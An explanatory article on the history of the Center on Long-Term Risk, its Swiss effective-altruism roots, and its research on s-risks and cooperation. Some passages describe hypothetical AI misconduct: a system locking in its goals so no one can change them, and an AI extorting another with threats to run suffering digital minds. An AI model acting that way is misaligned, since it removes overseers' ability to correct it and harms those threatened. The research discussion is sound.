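# The Center on Long-Term Risk: how a Swiss effective altruism project became a London research charity on AI and suffering

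## What is the Center on Long-Term Risk, and what does it mean by s-risks?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research charity in London, registered in England and Wales (number 1195079). Its staff study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause suffering on a very large scale, and how to prevent that. The November 2026 copy of its *Team* page lists nine core staff: a managing director, a research community manager, an operations manager, two conceptual researchers and four empirical researchers. It also lists four research affiliates, six trustees, six advisors and the eight summer research fellows of 2026.

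The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes its goal on its *About us* page as addressing "worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI". It currently focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. CLR also makes and recommends grants and tries to build a community of researchers around its priorities. In the Charity Commission's *CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* entry, the charity's first object is to advance education about emerging technologies, and the word "suffering" does not appear in any of its objects. CLR's concern with suffering comes from the movement in which it began and from a strand of moral philosophy.

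### Effective altruism, longtermism and suffering-focused ethics

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. CLR developed within one of the movement's Swiss organisations, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) in Basel, which ran CLR's research until the end of 2021. EAF's charter set the aim of improving the lives of "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible", by scientific methods. Sentient beings are those that can feel, so the aim covered animals as well as people. The charter listed poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies as areas of work, without ranking them.

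Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, gives one reason to put future technologies first. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* splits this view into a moral claim and an empirical one. The moral claim is that future beings matter and could make up the large majority of all the beings our actions affect. The empirical claim is that people today can predictably improve those future lives.

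Most of the doubt is about the empirical claim. An action's effects over thousands of years may depend on things nobody can now foresee, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni, CLR's research lead, answers with the idea of a persistent state, which the world would not leave for a very long time after entering it. If people can make a better persistent state more likely than a worse one, they need to forecast only until the world enters it. An AI system that beat its rivals and could stop anyone from changing its goals might lock in such a state, possibly this century. DiGiovanni concedes that it may still be very hard to tell which persistent states would lead to more suffering.

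Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. On the milder views, a great deal of happiness can make up for some additional suffering, but on the strictest, which include some forms of negative utilitarianism, no amount of good can make up for the worst kinds of suffering. DiGiovanni adds a related view about creating new lives, the Asymmetry, on which it is bad to create a life with more suffering than happiness but at best neutral to create a happy one. Someone can accept the Asymmetry and still think that existing people's happiness matters as much as their suffering.

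These views affect whether to work against human extinction. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor (2016) explained this with an exchange rate, the amount of happiness someone thinks is needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Preventing extinction makes a long future more likely, along with the happiness and suffering in it. This is an improvement by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds that person's exchange rate. If the expected ratio is 100 to 1, someone with an exchange rate of 1 will welcome the long future and someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 will not, even if they agree on every fact about it.

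Some well-known effective altruists had privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a ratio of future happiness to suffering of about 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor thought this far too high, but they accepted that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, if one weighs the two equally.

### S-risks and extinction

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed on Earth. Althaus and Gloor, who credit the writer Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term, define s-risks slightly differently, as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean large relative to the future suffering that people can expect to influence. Under their definition, if space settlement greatly increased the number of sentient beings, an event might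 cause more suffering than all of Earth's history and still be too small to count.

When Althaus and Gloor wrote, the established term was existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. They objected that this definition groups an empty future with a horrible one. Human extinction would end human suffering along with human happiness, whereas in an s-risk enormous numbers of beings would exist and suffer.

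Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. Most of the potential for good remains, so this is not an existential catastrophe, but they count it as an s-risk. People at CLR have not always defined s-risks the same way. In a 2017 talk, reproduced in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel, now a trustee, treated them as a subclass of existential risks. He described them as worse than extinction in scope, since they threaten all sentient life in the universe, and in severity, since they bring great harm as well as removing what is valuable. Althaus and Gloor's example does not fit easily into that description.

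An s-risk might arise, for example, from a conflict between two AI systems. One acts for people who care about the welfare of digital minds, meaning computer programs that can feel, if such programs are possible. The other is indifferent to welfare and wants more resources. It has no desire to cause suffering, but it can threaten to run vast numbers of suffering digital minds unless the first system gives way, and the threat has force because the first system cares about their welfare. Suppose the first system thinks the threat is a bluff and refuses. If the second then carries it out to keep its future threats credible, the suffering occurs although neither side wanted it, and both would have done better with a deal. Althaus and Gloor mention this kind of extortion, and DiGiovanni compares such conflicts to wars between rational human opponents. He also notes that it is philosophically controversial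 whether digital minds can suffer, and this particular example assumes they can.

DiGiovanni calls such cases agential, because an agent causes the suffering on purpose. He distinguishes them from incidental s-risks, in which suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and from natural ones, in which no agent causes it, as among wild animals.

Work against s-risks therefore overlaps only in part with the rest of AI safety. Much of that field is about alignment, or getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend. In the extortion case, the system that makes the threat might be perfectly aligned with an owner who does not care about digital minds. DiGiovanni thinks that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI, and that partial success could do harm. A training process that almost instils a concern for suffering, but gets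 the direction wrong, could produce a system that seeks suffering out, whereas a system with an unrelated goal would ignore it. He cites a harmless precedent at the AI company OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them.

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely s-risks are. Althaus and Gloor argue that there are many separate routes to astronomical suffering, so the chance of at least one may be fairly high even if each is improbable. This is sound as far as it goes, but it gives no number, and the combined probability of many very improbable routes can still be small. *‘S-risks’*, a profile Benjamin Hilton wrote in 2022 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, is the main outside assessment and is more sceptical. Hilton's answer depends on the definition. He thinks it quite possible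 that the future will contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, because it may contain many more individuals. But he guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself.

DiGiovanni agrees that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. He argues for working on them because few people do, and because avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than getting everything right. Outside evidence supports the first reason. Hilton estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. 80,000 Hours nonetheless still ranked s-risks below its core problems in July 2026, listing them under "Emerging priorities".

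### CLR's stated values

CLR says its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering in humans, other animals and artificial minds that may exist in future. It holds that even large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. The word "easily" allows for both strict and milder versions of this view. CLR also says that it works "within a framework of commonsensical value pluralism and with a strong focus on cooperation". Value pluralism is the position that more than one thing matters for its own sake, so CLR is prioritizing suffering without claiming that nothing else counts.

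The emphasis on cooperation addresses the worry that people who fear a bad future more than an empty one might obstruct those who want humanity to survive. Althaus and Gloor rejected such obstruction. They wanted people who work on s-risks to compromise with people who work against extinction, and to complement their efforts by focusing on what could go wrong if humanity survives. The reasons are partly respect for other people's values and partly practical. DiGiovanni gives the example of one group that lobbies governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money, and an agreement would have served each better.

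People can want to reduce s-risks without accepting suffering-focused ethics. Moral views disagree about what makes a future good, but nearly all of them condemn severe suffering on a huge scale. Someone unsure which view is right may therefore find s-risk reduction a safe choice, even if it is nobody's first choice. Moral uncertainty can also favour work against extinction, because humanity must survive to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that s-risks also tend to occur in futures no longer guided by human values, so the argument does not favour preventing extinction over reducing s-risks. His reply applies better to an AI takeover than to a disaster such as a lethal pandemic.

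### Names and legal bodies

The research project now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was known as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) from 2013 to March 2020. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), based in Basel, ran it under both names. The English charity was also once named Effective Altruism Foundation, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* page, but it is a separate body from the Swiss foundation. The Swiss foundation has its own entry in the Basel commercial register and, according to its own announcement, went into formal liquidation in December 2024.

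Most of the evidence for this history comes from CLR and EAF themselves: annual plans and reviews, accounts, CLR's *Transparency* page, and forum posts and notices such as the Center on Long-Term Risk's (2020) announcement of its new name and Jesse Clifton's *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*. Readers can check dates, legal status and finances against official registers, but few outsiders have written about the organisation.

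| Date | Event | Name and legal home | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Volunteers found the project, which has no expenses that year | FRI; volunteers | CLR |
| 2014 | The project records its first expenses, 28,422 US dollars | FRI; works with GBS Switzerland, a Basel association | CLR, EAF |
| November 2015 | GBS Switzerland transfers all its activities and funds to EAF | FRI; EAF | EAF |
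| September 2016 | Althaus and Gloor publish their essay on s-risks | FRI; EAF | Althaus and Gloor |
| 2018 | EAF hands off its community building in the German-speaking countries | FRI; EAF | CLR |
| 6 March 2020 | After a move to London, EAF announces the new name for FRI and retires its own brand | CLR; EAF | CLR |
| 7 July 2021 | The Charity Commission registers charity no. 1195079 | CLR; EAF | Charity Commission |
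| End of 2021 | CLR's operations move from EAF to the English charity | CLR; independent charity | CLR |
| 16 December 2024 | EAF enters formal liquidation | CLR; independent charity | EAF |
| January 2025 | Clifton announces that he is stepping down as executive director | CLR; independent charity | *Leadership change* |
| First half of 2026 | Research runs in two streams, on the character traits of language models and on safer ways for AI systems to bargain | CLR; independent charity | CLR |

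Older documents can be misleading on these points because CLR has put its present name into some texts from the FRI years. For instance, the online version of the 2016 essay calls the Center on Long-Term Risk the only organisation with s-risks as its main focus, although no organisation had that name until more than three years after the essay.

The *Center on Long-Term Risk* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, says that CLR is part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). That has been untrue since the end of 2021, so it was already wrong when an editor last changed the page in May 2023. The sentence was still there in July 2026, by which time EAF had ceased to operate. The mistake is understandable, since the two organisations stayed close after they separated. An older version of CLR's transparency page records that EAF went on supporting the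 new charity and collecting donations for it.

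## How did a Swiss humanist association become the Effective Altruism Foundation?

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) grew out of two associations in Basel. GBS Switzerland (GBS Schweiz in German) was a local chapter of the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German secular humanist foundation. Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH) was a smaller association in the same circle.

The entrepreneur Herbert Steffen founded the German parent in 2004, according to Wikipedia's *Giordano Bruno Foundation*. The foundation promotes evolutionary humanism, a non-religious outlook that bases its view of human beings on science. The theme of a launch event at the University of Zurich in April 2014 was animals, humans and machines, according to its flyer, GBS Schweiz's *Evolutionärer Humanismus* (2014). The Swiss association was already active in 2013, as EAF's records include a report on its activities that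 year.

Holly Morgan, a former director of a charity that promotes giving to the world's poorest people, was one of the few outsiders to describe the group in its early years. She joined about 30 people at a camp in a Swiss ski resort and wrote about it, apparently in 2013, in The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland*. By then the Swiss had started GBS Switzerland, several student groups and the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), and that summer they added EACH to connect them. Morgan thought their biggest success so far was a brief ban on meat in their university cafeteria, which led to 150 newspaper articles. She also noticed that effective altruists in Switzerland and Sweden cared more about animal activism than those in English-speaking countries.

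Tax explains why both associations paid for the same work. EACH obtained tax-deductible status a little earlier than GBS Switzerland, as the Effective Altruism Foundation explains on its transparency page. Some large early donations therefore went to EACH, which then hired some of the staff. Of the 795,369 Swiss francs in donations that the two associations allocated in 2014, EACH accounted for 180,053, a little over a fifth. (The present-day association EA Switzerland also uses the abbreviation EACH, but it came from a later merger of groups in Geneva and Zurich.)

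GBS Switzerland became inactive after its transfer to the new foundation in November 2015. The accounts for that year show transfers of 289,006 francs from GBS Switzerland and 6,502 from EACH, which was then dissolved on 15 December. That month the German parent, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, updated its web page *Effective Altruism* to tell donors that a separate foundation had emerged from its Swiss chapter.

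A Swiss association answers to its members, while a foundation has no members and its board must follow the purpose in its charter. EAF's purpose was very broad. Besides the four areas of work mentioned above, from poverty to future technologies, the charter made EAF a "think tank" on effective ethical behaviour and a promoter of effective altruism as a philosophy and a movement. The founder also reserved the right to change the purpose. The purpose clause uses the word "suffering" only once, in a phrase about animals. Its general aim was to make lives better, and increasing happiness serves that aim just as reducing suffering does.

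First-hand sources confirm two of EAF's founders. Lucius Caviola describes himself on his website as its co-founder and former director. EAF called Adriano Mannino, a philosopher, a co-founder and "the main creative mind behind many of our activities" in an undated notice about his departure. Mannino had also been president of the board. Jonas Vollmer's role as a manager is easier to document than his role as a founder. He had studied medicine and economics, and by late 2018 he and Stefan Torges were EAF's co-executive directors, according to its *Our plans for 2019*.

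### Poker players, ballots and other people's donations

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) grew out of Mannino's difficulty in publicly persuading people that some charities do far more good than others. Many found it cold-hearted to rank charities at all. *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities* (Goldstein, 2014), a story for the American broadcaster NPR, describes how Mannino looked for people who had money and were comfortable with rankings, and found professional poker players. Liv Boeree, who had once won a $1.6 million prize, had dinner with him in Switzerland and was convinced.

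They launched REG in 2014 with several others. EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* lists the founders as Boeree and three fellow players, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber, and omits Mannino. But the charity evaluator GiveWell described REG as a project of GBS Switzerland, which fits Goldstein's account. Members pledged at least 2% of their winnings. Martin Jacobson wore a REG patch when he won the main event of that year's World Series of Poker, and promised hundreds of thousands of dollars.

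Another player, Dan Colman, had objected that poker professionals live off amateurs who lose more than they can afford. REG's founders answered him in GBS Schweiz's *Helping people through poker* (2014). They accepted that the losses were real but argued that another professional would otherwise win the money and probably give less away. They also compared the harm with the good that donations could do, saying that 500 dollars a year could protect 1,000 children from parasitic worms, but they put no number on the harm. Their case also depends on how much a player gives, which under the pledge could be as little as 2%.

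By EAF's count, REG advised more than 500 donors and raised over 14 million dollars that effective charities would not otherwise have received, at a cost of little more than 500,000. More than 6 million of this went to fight poverty, over 3.5 million to reduce risks from emerging technologies and over 3 million to animal welfare. Nobody can observe what donors would have done without REG, so the total depends on EAF's own judgement. At the end of 2017, EAF put the sum raised from the poker industry at only about 3 million euros. If that figure counts the same kind of donation as the 14 million dollars, most of the money came later. EAF thought at the time that there was little room left to grow in poker, and attempts to copy the model in e-sports, fantasy sports and finance had already failed.

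Sentience Politics campaigned for animals. EAF has dated the project's launch to both 2013 and 2014, but 2013 is probably right, because the project accounted for about a quarter of the group's spending that year. Mannino was a co-initiator, according to a University of Fribourg lecture notice, *Sentience Politics* (2015), and he argued that plant-based diets were good for people and the environment as well as for animals.

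Its main tool was the Swiss ballot initiative, which lets citizens force a public vote on a proposal if they collect enough signatures. The authorities may respond with a milder counterproposal, and the sponsors often withdraw their own proposal in return. EAF also used a ballot initiative for development aid in the city of Zurich.

| Place | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| City of Zurich | Sustainable food | Counterproposal passed in November 2017 with 60% |
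| Basel | Sustainable food | Rejected in March 2018, with 67% against |
| Lucerne | Sustainable food | Counterproposal passed in September 2018 with 60% |
| Berlin, Friedrichshain-Kreuzberg | Sustainable food | The authorities adopted a weaker version without a vote in about 2018 |
| City of Zurich | More money for effective development aid | Counterproposal passed in November 2019 with 70% |
| Canton of Basel-Stadt | Basic rights for primates | Rejected in 2022, with 75% against |
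| Switzerland | Ban on factory farming | Rejected in 2022, with 37% in favour |

The successes on food helped animals less than one would expect from the percentages. The original proposals were for plant-based and animal-friendly food, whereas the counterproposals were only for sustainable or environmentally friendly food. Vollmer, who posts on the EA Forum as Jonas V, helped draft the proposed national ban on factory farming and had given it a 3% chance of passing.

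In 2016, EAF asked the city of Zurich to give 1% of its budget to highly effective aid charities. This would have raised the city's aid spending from about 3 million dollars a year to 87 million, and the city council opposed it. EAF then negotiated a counterproposal with the council and withdrew its original proposal. Voters accepted the counterproposal, which was expected to raise spending to about 8 million dollars a year and required the city to consider research on effectiveness. Caviola's website conflates the two proposals, describing the 8 million as 1% of the budget.

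The Effective Altruism Foundation estimates on its projects page that the campaign cost about 25,000 dollars in cash and 190,000 in staff time, and that it raised between 20 and 160 million dollars in today's money. The foundation assumes that the higher budget lasts for about 50 years. Its estimate covers only the amount raised, and much of that was likely to go to large local charities that the foundation would not have chosen.

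EAF also built up the effective altruism movement in Switzerland, Germany and Austria. It supported more than 30 local groups, ran conferences in Basel and Berlin, offered career advice and published seven policy papers. Most of the money it handled, however, was donations meant for other charities. People in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands could give to EAF, name a charity abroad, often an American one, and still claim tax relief. EAF passed on more than 19 million euros of these donations between 2014 and 2021. Grants to other organisations already made up 65% of the group's spending in 2015.

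### Was reducing suffering the common aim?

EAF's projects page describes all this work as "aimed at doing the most good in terms of reducing suffering". The current version of the page dates from after 2021, when EAF had little work left except supporting the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), so the description could be hindsight.

There is earlier evidence of this concern with suffering. In his 2014 report, Goldstein described Mannino as an advocate of giving to the charities that do the most to reduce suffering. REG's founders wrote in the same year that they had started it to prevent unnecessary suffering. The German parent argued that Sentience Politics campaigned about cafeteria menus because changes in food could prevent a great deal of suffering for little effort. In a funding appeal for research on wild animals, the Foundational Research Institute (2016) described plans to spend 140,000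 dollars together with Sentience Politics on research, outreach and movement building to reduce those animals' suffering.

These statements use similar language, but they are weak evidence that reducing suffering took priority over increasing happiness. Almost any good charity reduces suffering, and someone who cared equally about happiness could have supported every project on the list. According to Goldstein, one of the main criteria for REG's charities was the cost of saving a life. That is a different aim from reducing suffering, although bed nets against malaria do both.

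EAF's projects competed for money. In 2016 donors gave the foundation 877,918 francs without conditions and 372,375 francs for particular projects.

| Project | Share of unrestricted donations | Share of earmarked donations |
|---|---|---|
| FRI | 50% | 14% |
| Outreach | 32% | 14% |
| Sentience Politics | 10% | 36% |
| REG | 8% | 36% |

Donors preferred the poker and animal projects when they chose where their money went, but the board gave half the money it allocated to FRI, the project most directly concerned with suffering in the long-term future. The comparison is imperfect because the board also considered what donors wanted and how much money each project could use.

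In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) told supporters that development work and the processing of tax-deductible donations would be among the first things it cut if money ran short. Gifts without conditions would mostly go to community building and FRI. As part of its community work, EAF planned to count how many people changed careers to reduce s-risks. In fundraising, it gave special priority to projects that would improve the long-term future.

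The donors who used the tax service had other priorities. In 2017 about 90% of their money went to charities that fight poverty and about 5% to animal and environmental groups. The remaining 5% went to AI safety research and projects to support the movement. EAF chose which organisations donors could support through the service, but donors decided how to divide their money. The leaders' aim of reducing suffering guided the money they were free to direct, but it does not explain most of the money that EAF moved.

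### Growth, departures and spin-offs

During 2016 EAF doubled from about 12.5 to 25 full-time positions. Its executive management changed at the end of that year, and the new leaders decided that it had grown too fast in some areas without enough long-term planning, according to EAF's *Annual Review 2017*. They cut the staff to 18.5 positions, with about half the reduction coming from the departure of Sentience Politics. They also began to call EAF a project incubator instead of a think tank, the term in its charter. Its new vision was a world without extreme suffering, with special attention to s-risks.

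Mannino left the board during these changes, but the exact date is uncertain. EAF gave several reasons, including his wish to do research and writing, possible conflicts of interest with new projects, and "strategic differences" with the management. It did not explain the differences. It wrote that both sides still shared the goal of reducing the suffering of all sentient beings, so by its account they disagreed about how to achieve it.

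Sentience Politics became independent in 2017. It had started to expand abroad in the second half of 2016, but EAF dropped the plan early the next year. By then the project was doing two different jobs, campaigning in Swiss politics and studying which kinds of animal advocacy are effective. EAF thought the political side would do better on its own, so it split the project in two. Sentience Politics kept the Swiss campaigns, including the one against factory farming, and Vollmer and Tobias Pulver stayed on its board as volunteers.

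Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese took the research side into a new organisation, the Sentience Institute, with a $60,000 grant from EAF. The institute studies how people come to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, and one of its first projects drew lessons from the British antislavery movement. EAF was pleased with the result but admitted that the process had been slow and exhausting, with long periods of uncertainty for both sides.

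Research on wild animals had been part of Sentience Politics until the split. People at FRI had also been interested in the subject from early on. In February 2015, GBS Switzerland published *Brian Tomasik*, an interview on the subject with FRI's director, whom it introduced as "our researcher". EAF considered wild-animal research one of its strongest research areas and kept it as a separate project, Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which started in June 2017. Its staff drew on ecology, biology and economics to look for policies that would reduce wild animals' suffering.

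EAF gave this project office support but none of its unrestricted money, even though it considered the scale of the suffering the project studied enormous. The project relied on donations earmarked for it, and at the end of 2017 it had one month of reserves, compared with 16 months for FRI. In 2019 it merged with another group, Utility Farm, to form Wild Animal Initiative, an independent organisation that tries to establish wild animal welfare as an academic field.

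## What did the Foundational Research Institute study in its first years?

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) began in July 2013 as a group of volunteers, more than two years before EAF existed. It spent no money that year. Many of its early ideas came from Brian Tomasik, an American software engineer who had been publishing essays on ethics on his website since 2006.

### Brian Tomasik and the founding of FRI

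Tomasik got into the habit of writing philosophy at school, where an English teacher assigned a weekly 500-word journal entry. In June 2006, aged 19, he wrote to David Pearce, who argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* for using biotechnology to end suffering in all living things. Tomasik recalls in *History of this website* that Pearce urged him to start a website and reserved a domain for him.

Tomasik says that before 2006 he was "a very ordinary utilitarian" who thought creating new happiness was a moral priority. In 2006 he came to believe that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. Pearce's writing influenced him, as did a friend who thought no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. In 2008 he renamed the site from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering", partly for the tactical reason that many people dislike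 utilitarianism but almost everyone supports reducing suffering. By 2013 the site had about 145 page views a day.

Tomasik worked at Microsoft on the Bing search engine from 2009 to 2013. Few people read his essays, but they mattered in the effective altruism movement. The EA Forum's entry on Tomasik credits him with the first explicit case for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate more. It also suggests he did more than anyone else to establish the field of wild animal welfare.

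On 11 July 2013 Tomasik started a poll on Facebook to find a name for a new organisation that would study future suffering. FRI's web domain was registered on 30 August, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Tomasik left Microsoft in October to concentrate on research.

Accounts of who founded FRI differ in emphasis. Tomasik writes that he "helped to start" it. An older team page of the Center on Long-Term Risk describes Jonas Vollmer and Lucius Caviola, both leading figures at EAF, as co-founders. EAF writes that "we founded" it, where "we" can only mean people in the Swiss group, because EAF did not exist yet. These accounts are compatible if Tomasik and the Swiss group set up FRI together, but none gives a full list of founders.

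FRI and its Swiss partners were hard to tell apart at first. GBS Switzerland described its research in 2014 as a collaboration with FRI, published on FRI's website and on a blog called Crucial Considerations. The Effective Altruism Foundation lists that blog as a GBS Switzerland project, while Rice lists it as one of FRI's.

### The early researchers

Lukas Gloor was working with Tomasik by autumn 2015, when FRI was looking for another researcher and asked applicants to contact either of them. Also in 2015, Kaj Sotala received one of the first AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation. Rice's 2018 timeline places Sotala at FRI, but it is unclear from the timeline whether he was already there when he won the grant. Caspar Oesterheld was a researcher from 2016 to 2018 and worked on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose.

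David Althaus wrote the 2016 essay on s-risks with Gloor and later became president of EAF's board. Max Daniel represented FRI at a conference in Boston in June 2017, and Tobias Baumann was writing for it by February 2018.

FRI also had unpaid advisers. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, announced in *Advisor at the Foundational Research Institute* (2016) that he had become one. He quoted FRI's stated purpose, to examine "how humanity can best reduce suffering in the future". FRI's description listed AI, international relations, sociology, public policy and animal welfare among the relevant subjects, without singling any out. Pearce, who had helped Tomasik start his website, later appeared on the list of advisers.

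### From wild animals to distant universes

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, written before FRI existed, Tomasik (2011) doubted that human values would control a wave of space settlement spreading from Earth. He thought settlement would probably increase total suffering even if they did. He still opposed trying to stop it, because many people care a great deal about humanity's spread into space. He proposed that people who want to reduce suffering let others pursue settlement in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering.

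His forecast is only about total suffering, so someone who gives happiness equal weight could accept it and still welcome space settlement.

FRI's work on wild animals also started from numbers. A paper on the importance of wild-animal suffering, summarized in the Center on Long-Term Risk's publication list, *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, argues that animal advocates should consider concentrating on suffering in nature because wild animals vastly outnumber animals on factory farms. Redesigning ecosystems to be more humane might be valuable in theory, but FRI thought it more effective for the time being to persuade activists and academics to care about the problem. The number of wild animals indicates how large the problem could be, but not whether anyone could reduce the suffering without causing more of it elsewhere.

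Other papers extended this concern to computer programs. In reinforcement learning, developers train a program by rewarding some of its actions and penalising others, much as animals learn from pleasure and pain. FRI's paper on the subject concluded that such programs have some chance of being sentient and deserving moral consideration, particularly as they become more sophisticated. This claim allows for a chance as small as one in a million, but even that could matter if people ran enormous numbers of these programs. In a dialogue, FRI also considered whether parts of a future superintelligent system might suffer while carrying out its internal tasks.

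These papers relied on disputed views of consciousness. Tomasik favoured a kind of panpsychism, the idea that mind in some form is present throughout the physical world. In July 2017 Mike Johnson criticised FRI on the EA Forum for its "Type-A materialism", the view that nothing about consciousness remains to be explained once science has explained what a brain does. If that view is right, whether a particular program suffers may depend only on how people decide to use the word "suffer", which would make it harder to say what reducing suffering means.

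The Center on Long-Term Risk now states that its practical priorities are "largely independent" of its views on consciousness, and that these papers do not necessarily reflect a consensus. The claim of independence is convincing for its work on cooperation, which can be useful whatever consciousness is. It is less convincing for its research on digital minds, since there would be no digital suffering to prevent if programs could not feel.

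FRI also studied what makes an experience good or bad. Hedonists hold that pleasure is good and pain is bad in themselves. *Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) proposed instead that an experience is bad when it contains a craving, a felt need to change something about it. On this view, someone calmly meditating or fully absorbed in a task has no such need, so more intense pleasure would not improve their experience, although it can be useful for other reasons.

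If Gloor is right, the happiness of new beings cannot make up for the suffering of others, because it meets no need that existed before. Readers who think joy is valuable for its own sake will reject his starting point. Gloor did not present tranquilism as a complete moral theory. He allowed that things other than experiences might matter, and noted that people can accept suffering-focused ethics for different reasons.

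Much of FRI's early research was about how people with different values could cooperate. In one paper on compromise, FRI mainly argued that competing groups can often do better by agreeing than by fighting, and that a future without compromise could be many times worse. In another, it warned that a pandemic or a nuclear war might make later compromise harder by starting an AI arms race between nations.

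Oesterheld took the idea of cooperation much further in August 2017, in a paper on what he called multiverse-wide cooperation. He began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. Suppose two agents live too far apart to affect each other's decisions. Each can give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 3 units of what the other values. If both help, each gains 2 units, and if both refuse, each gains nothing.

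Let *p* be the probability that the other agent helps if this one does, and *q* the probability that the other helps if this one refuses. Helping is worth 3*p* − 1 on average and refusing is worth 3*q*, so helping is better when *p* − *q* is more than one third. Two exact copies would make the same choice, so *p* would be 1 and *q* would be 0. Less similar agents might still think alike enough for helping to be better.

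A large enough universe, or a set of many universes, could contain very many agents who reason alike but want different things. Each would then have reason to promote some of what the others value, expecting them to do the same. People now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The argument depends on treating one's own choice as evidence about what others choose. Many decision theorists reject this and count only what a choice causes, so to them helping a distant stranger is just a loss. Even someone who accepts the argument has to guess what the distant agents want.

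FRI's work on AI was more practical. In a paper on "fail-safe" measures, it proposed making AI failures less harmful, because they could differ enormously in how much suffering they involve. FRI thought this approach was more neglected than trying to achieve one ideal outcome. Baumann's February 2018 post on protecting AI systems from threats was an early example of the work on conflict that FRI set out in its 2019 research agenda.

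FRI also published an argument against giving so much weight to the distant future. If there is a reasonable chance that most copies of us live in short-lived simulations run by advanced civilisations, then each of our good deeds in the short term would occur many times over, but most of our copies would have no distant future to improve. This makes helping people and animals today look more important by comparison, though how much more depends on how likely one thinks the simulations are.

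### How the term "s-risk" arose and spread

The Effective Altruism Foundation is only partly right in claiming that CLR "developed the concept" of s-risks to describe a class of risks from advanced AI systems. Tomasik wrote the first version of his essay on astronomical suffering in December 2011, about a year and a half before FRI began, and it was about space settlement in general. Althaus and Gloor gave him most of the credit for the term. They also noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "hyper-existential catastrophe" for a similar idea.

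In September 2016, Althaus and Gloor published an FRI essay that turned Tomasik's idea into a named category, s-risks, and made a general argument for prioritizing it. DiGiovanni later cited the essay for its definition of s-risks. Althaus and Gloor addressed people with many different values, not only those who already put suffering first.

Althaus and Gloor thought that people neglect these risks because they avoid thinking about horrific possibilities and find working towards a utopia more inspiring than trying to prevent a disaster. They also warned against assuming that technology makes life better, since its record for farm animals is bad. These are reasonable grounds for doubting extreme optimism, but people who spend their days imagining terrible futures may also come to overestimate how likely they are.

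Althaus and Gloor also argued, as DiGiovanni did later, that avoiding the worst outcomes could be easier than achieving an excellent one, which requires many things to go right. They presented this as plausible, not established. It depends on whether anyone can identify the bad outcomes early enough to avoid them.

The essay's definition of an s-risk has probably changed since 2016. The current text, last edited in August 2019, measures an s-risk against the future suffering that people can expect to influence. CLR adopted that wording after critics objected to the older one. One critic thought the essay's own example, a future with ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one, would be wonderful and not something to prevent. In his 2017 talk, Daniel had used a simpler comparison, the total suffering in Earth's history.

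The talk, at the Effective Altruism Global conference in Boston, introduced s-risks to people who had never heard of them. Daniel began with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man called Matt has to get a digital copy of a woman to run her owner's home. When she refuses, he speeds up her sense of time so that she experiences months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel used the story to show that severe suffering can happen without anyone wanting it, since Matt only wants her to obey.

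He then described how this might happen on a much larger scale. The first sentient programs might be unable to communicate, so their makers could cause them to suffer without noticing. A powerful AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, might run simulations of sentient beings to learn something useful. Conflict between agents could also lead to suffering on this scale.

Daniel argued that people should not work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks, since a terrible risk may be too unlikely, or too hard to reduce, to deserve priority. But he thought s-risks "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about extinction were already discussing. This does not follow, because Daniel's main examples need both powerful AI and sentient programs, while an AI could kill everyone even if no computer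 program can ever feel anything. Each additional condition makes an outcome less likely, and he acknowledged that philosophers disagree about artificial sentience.

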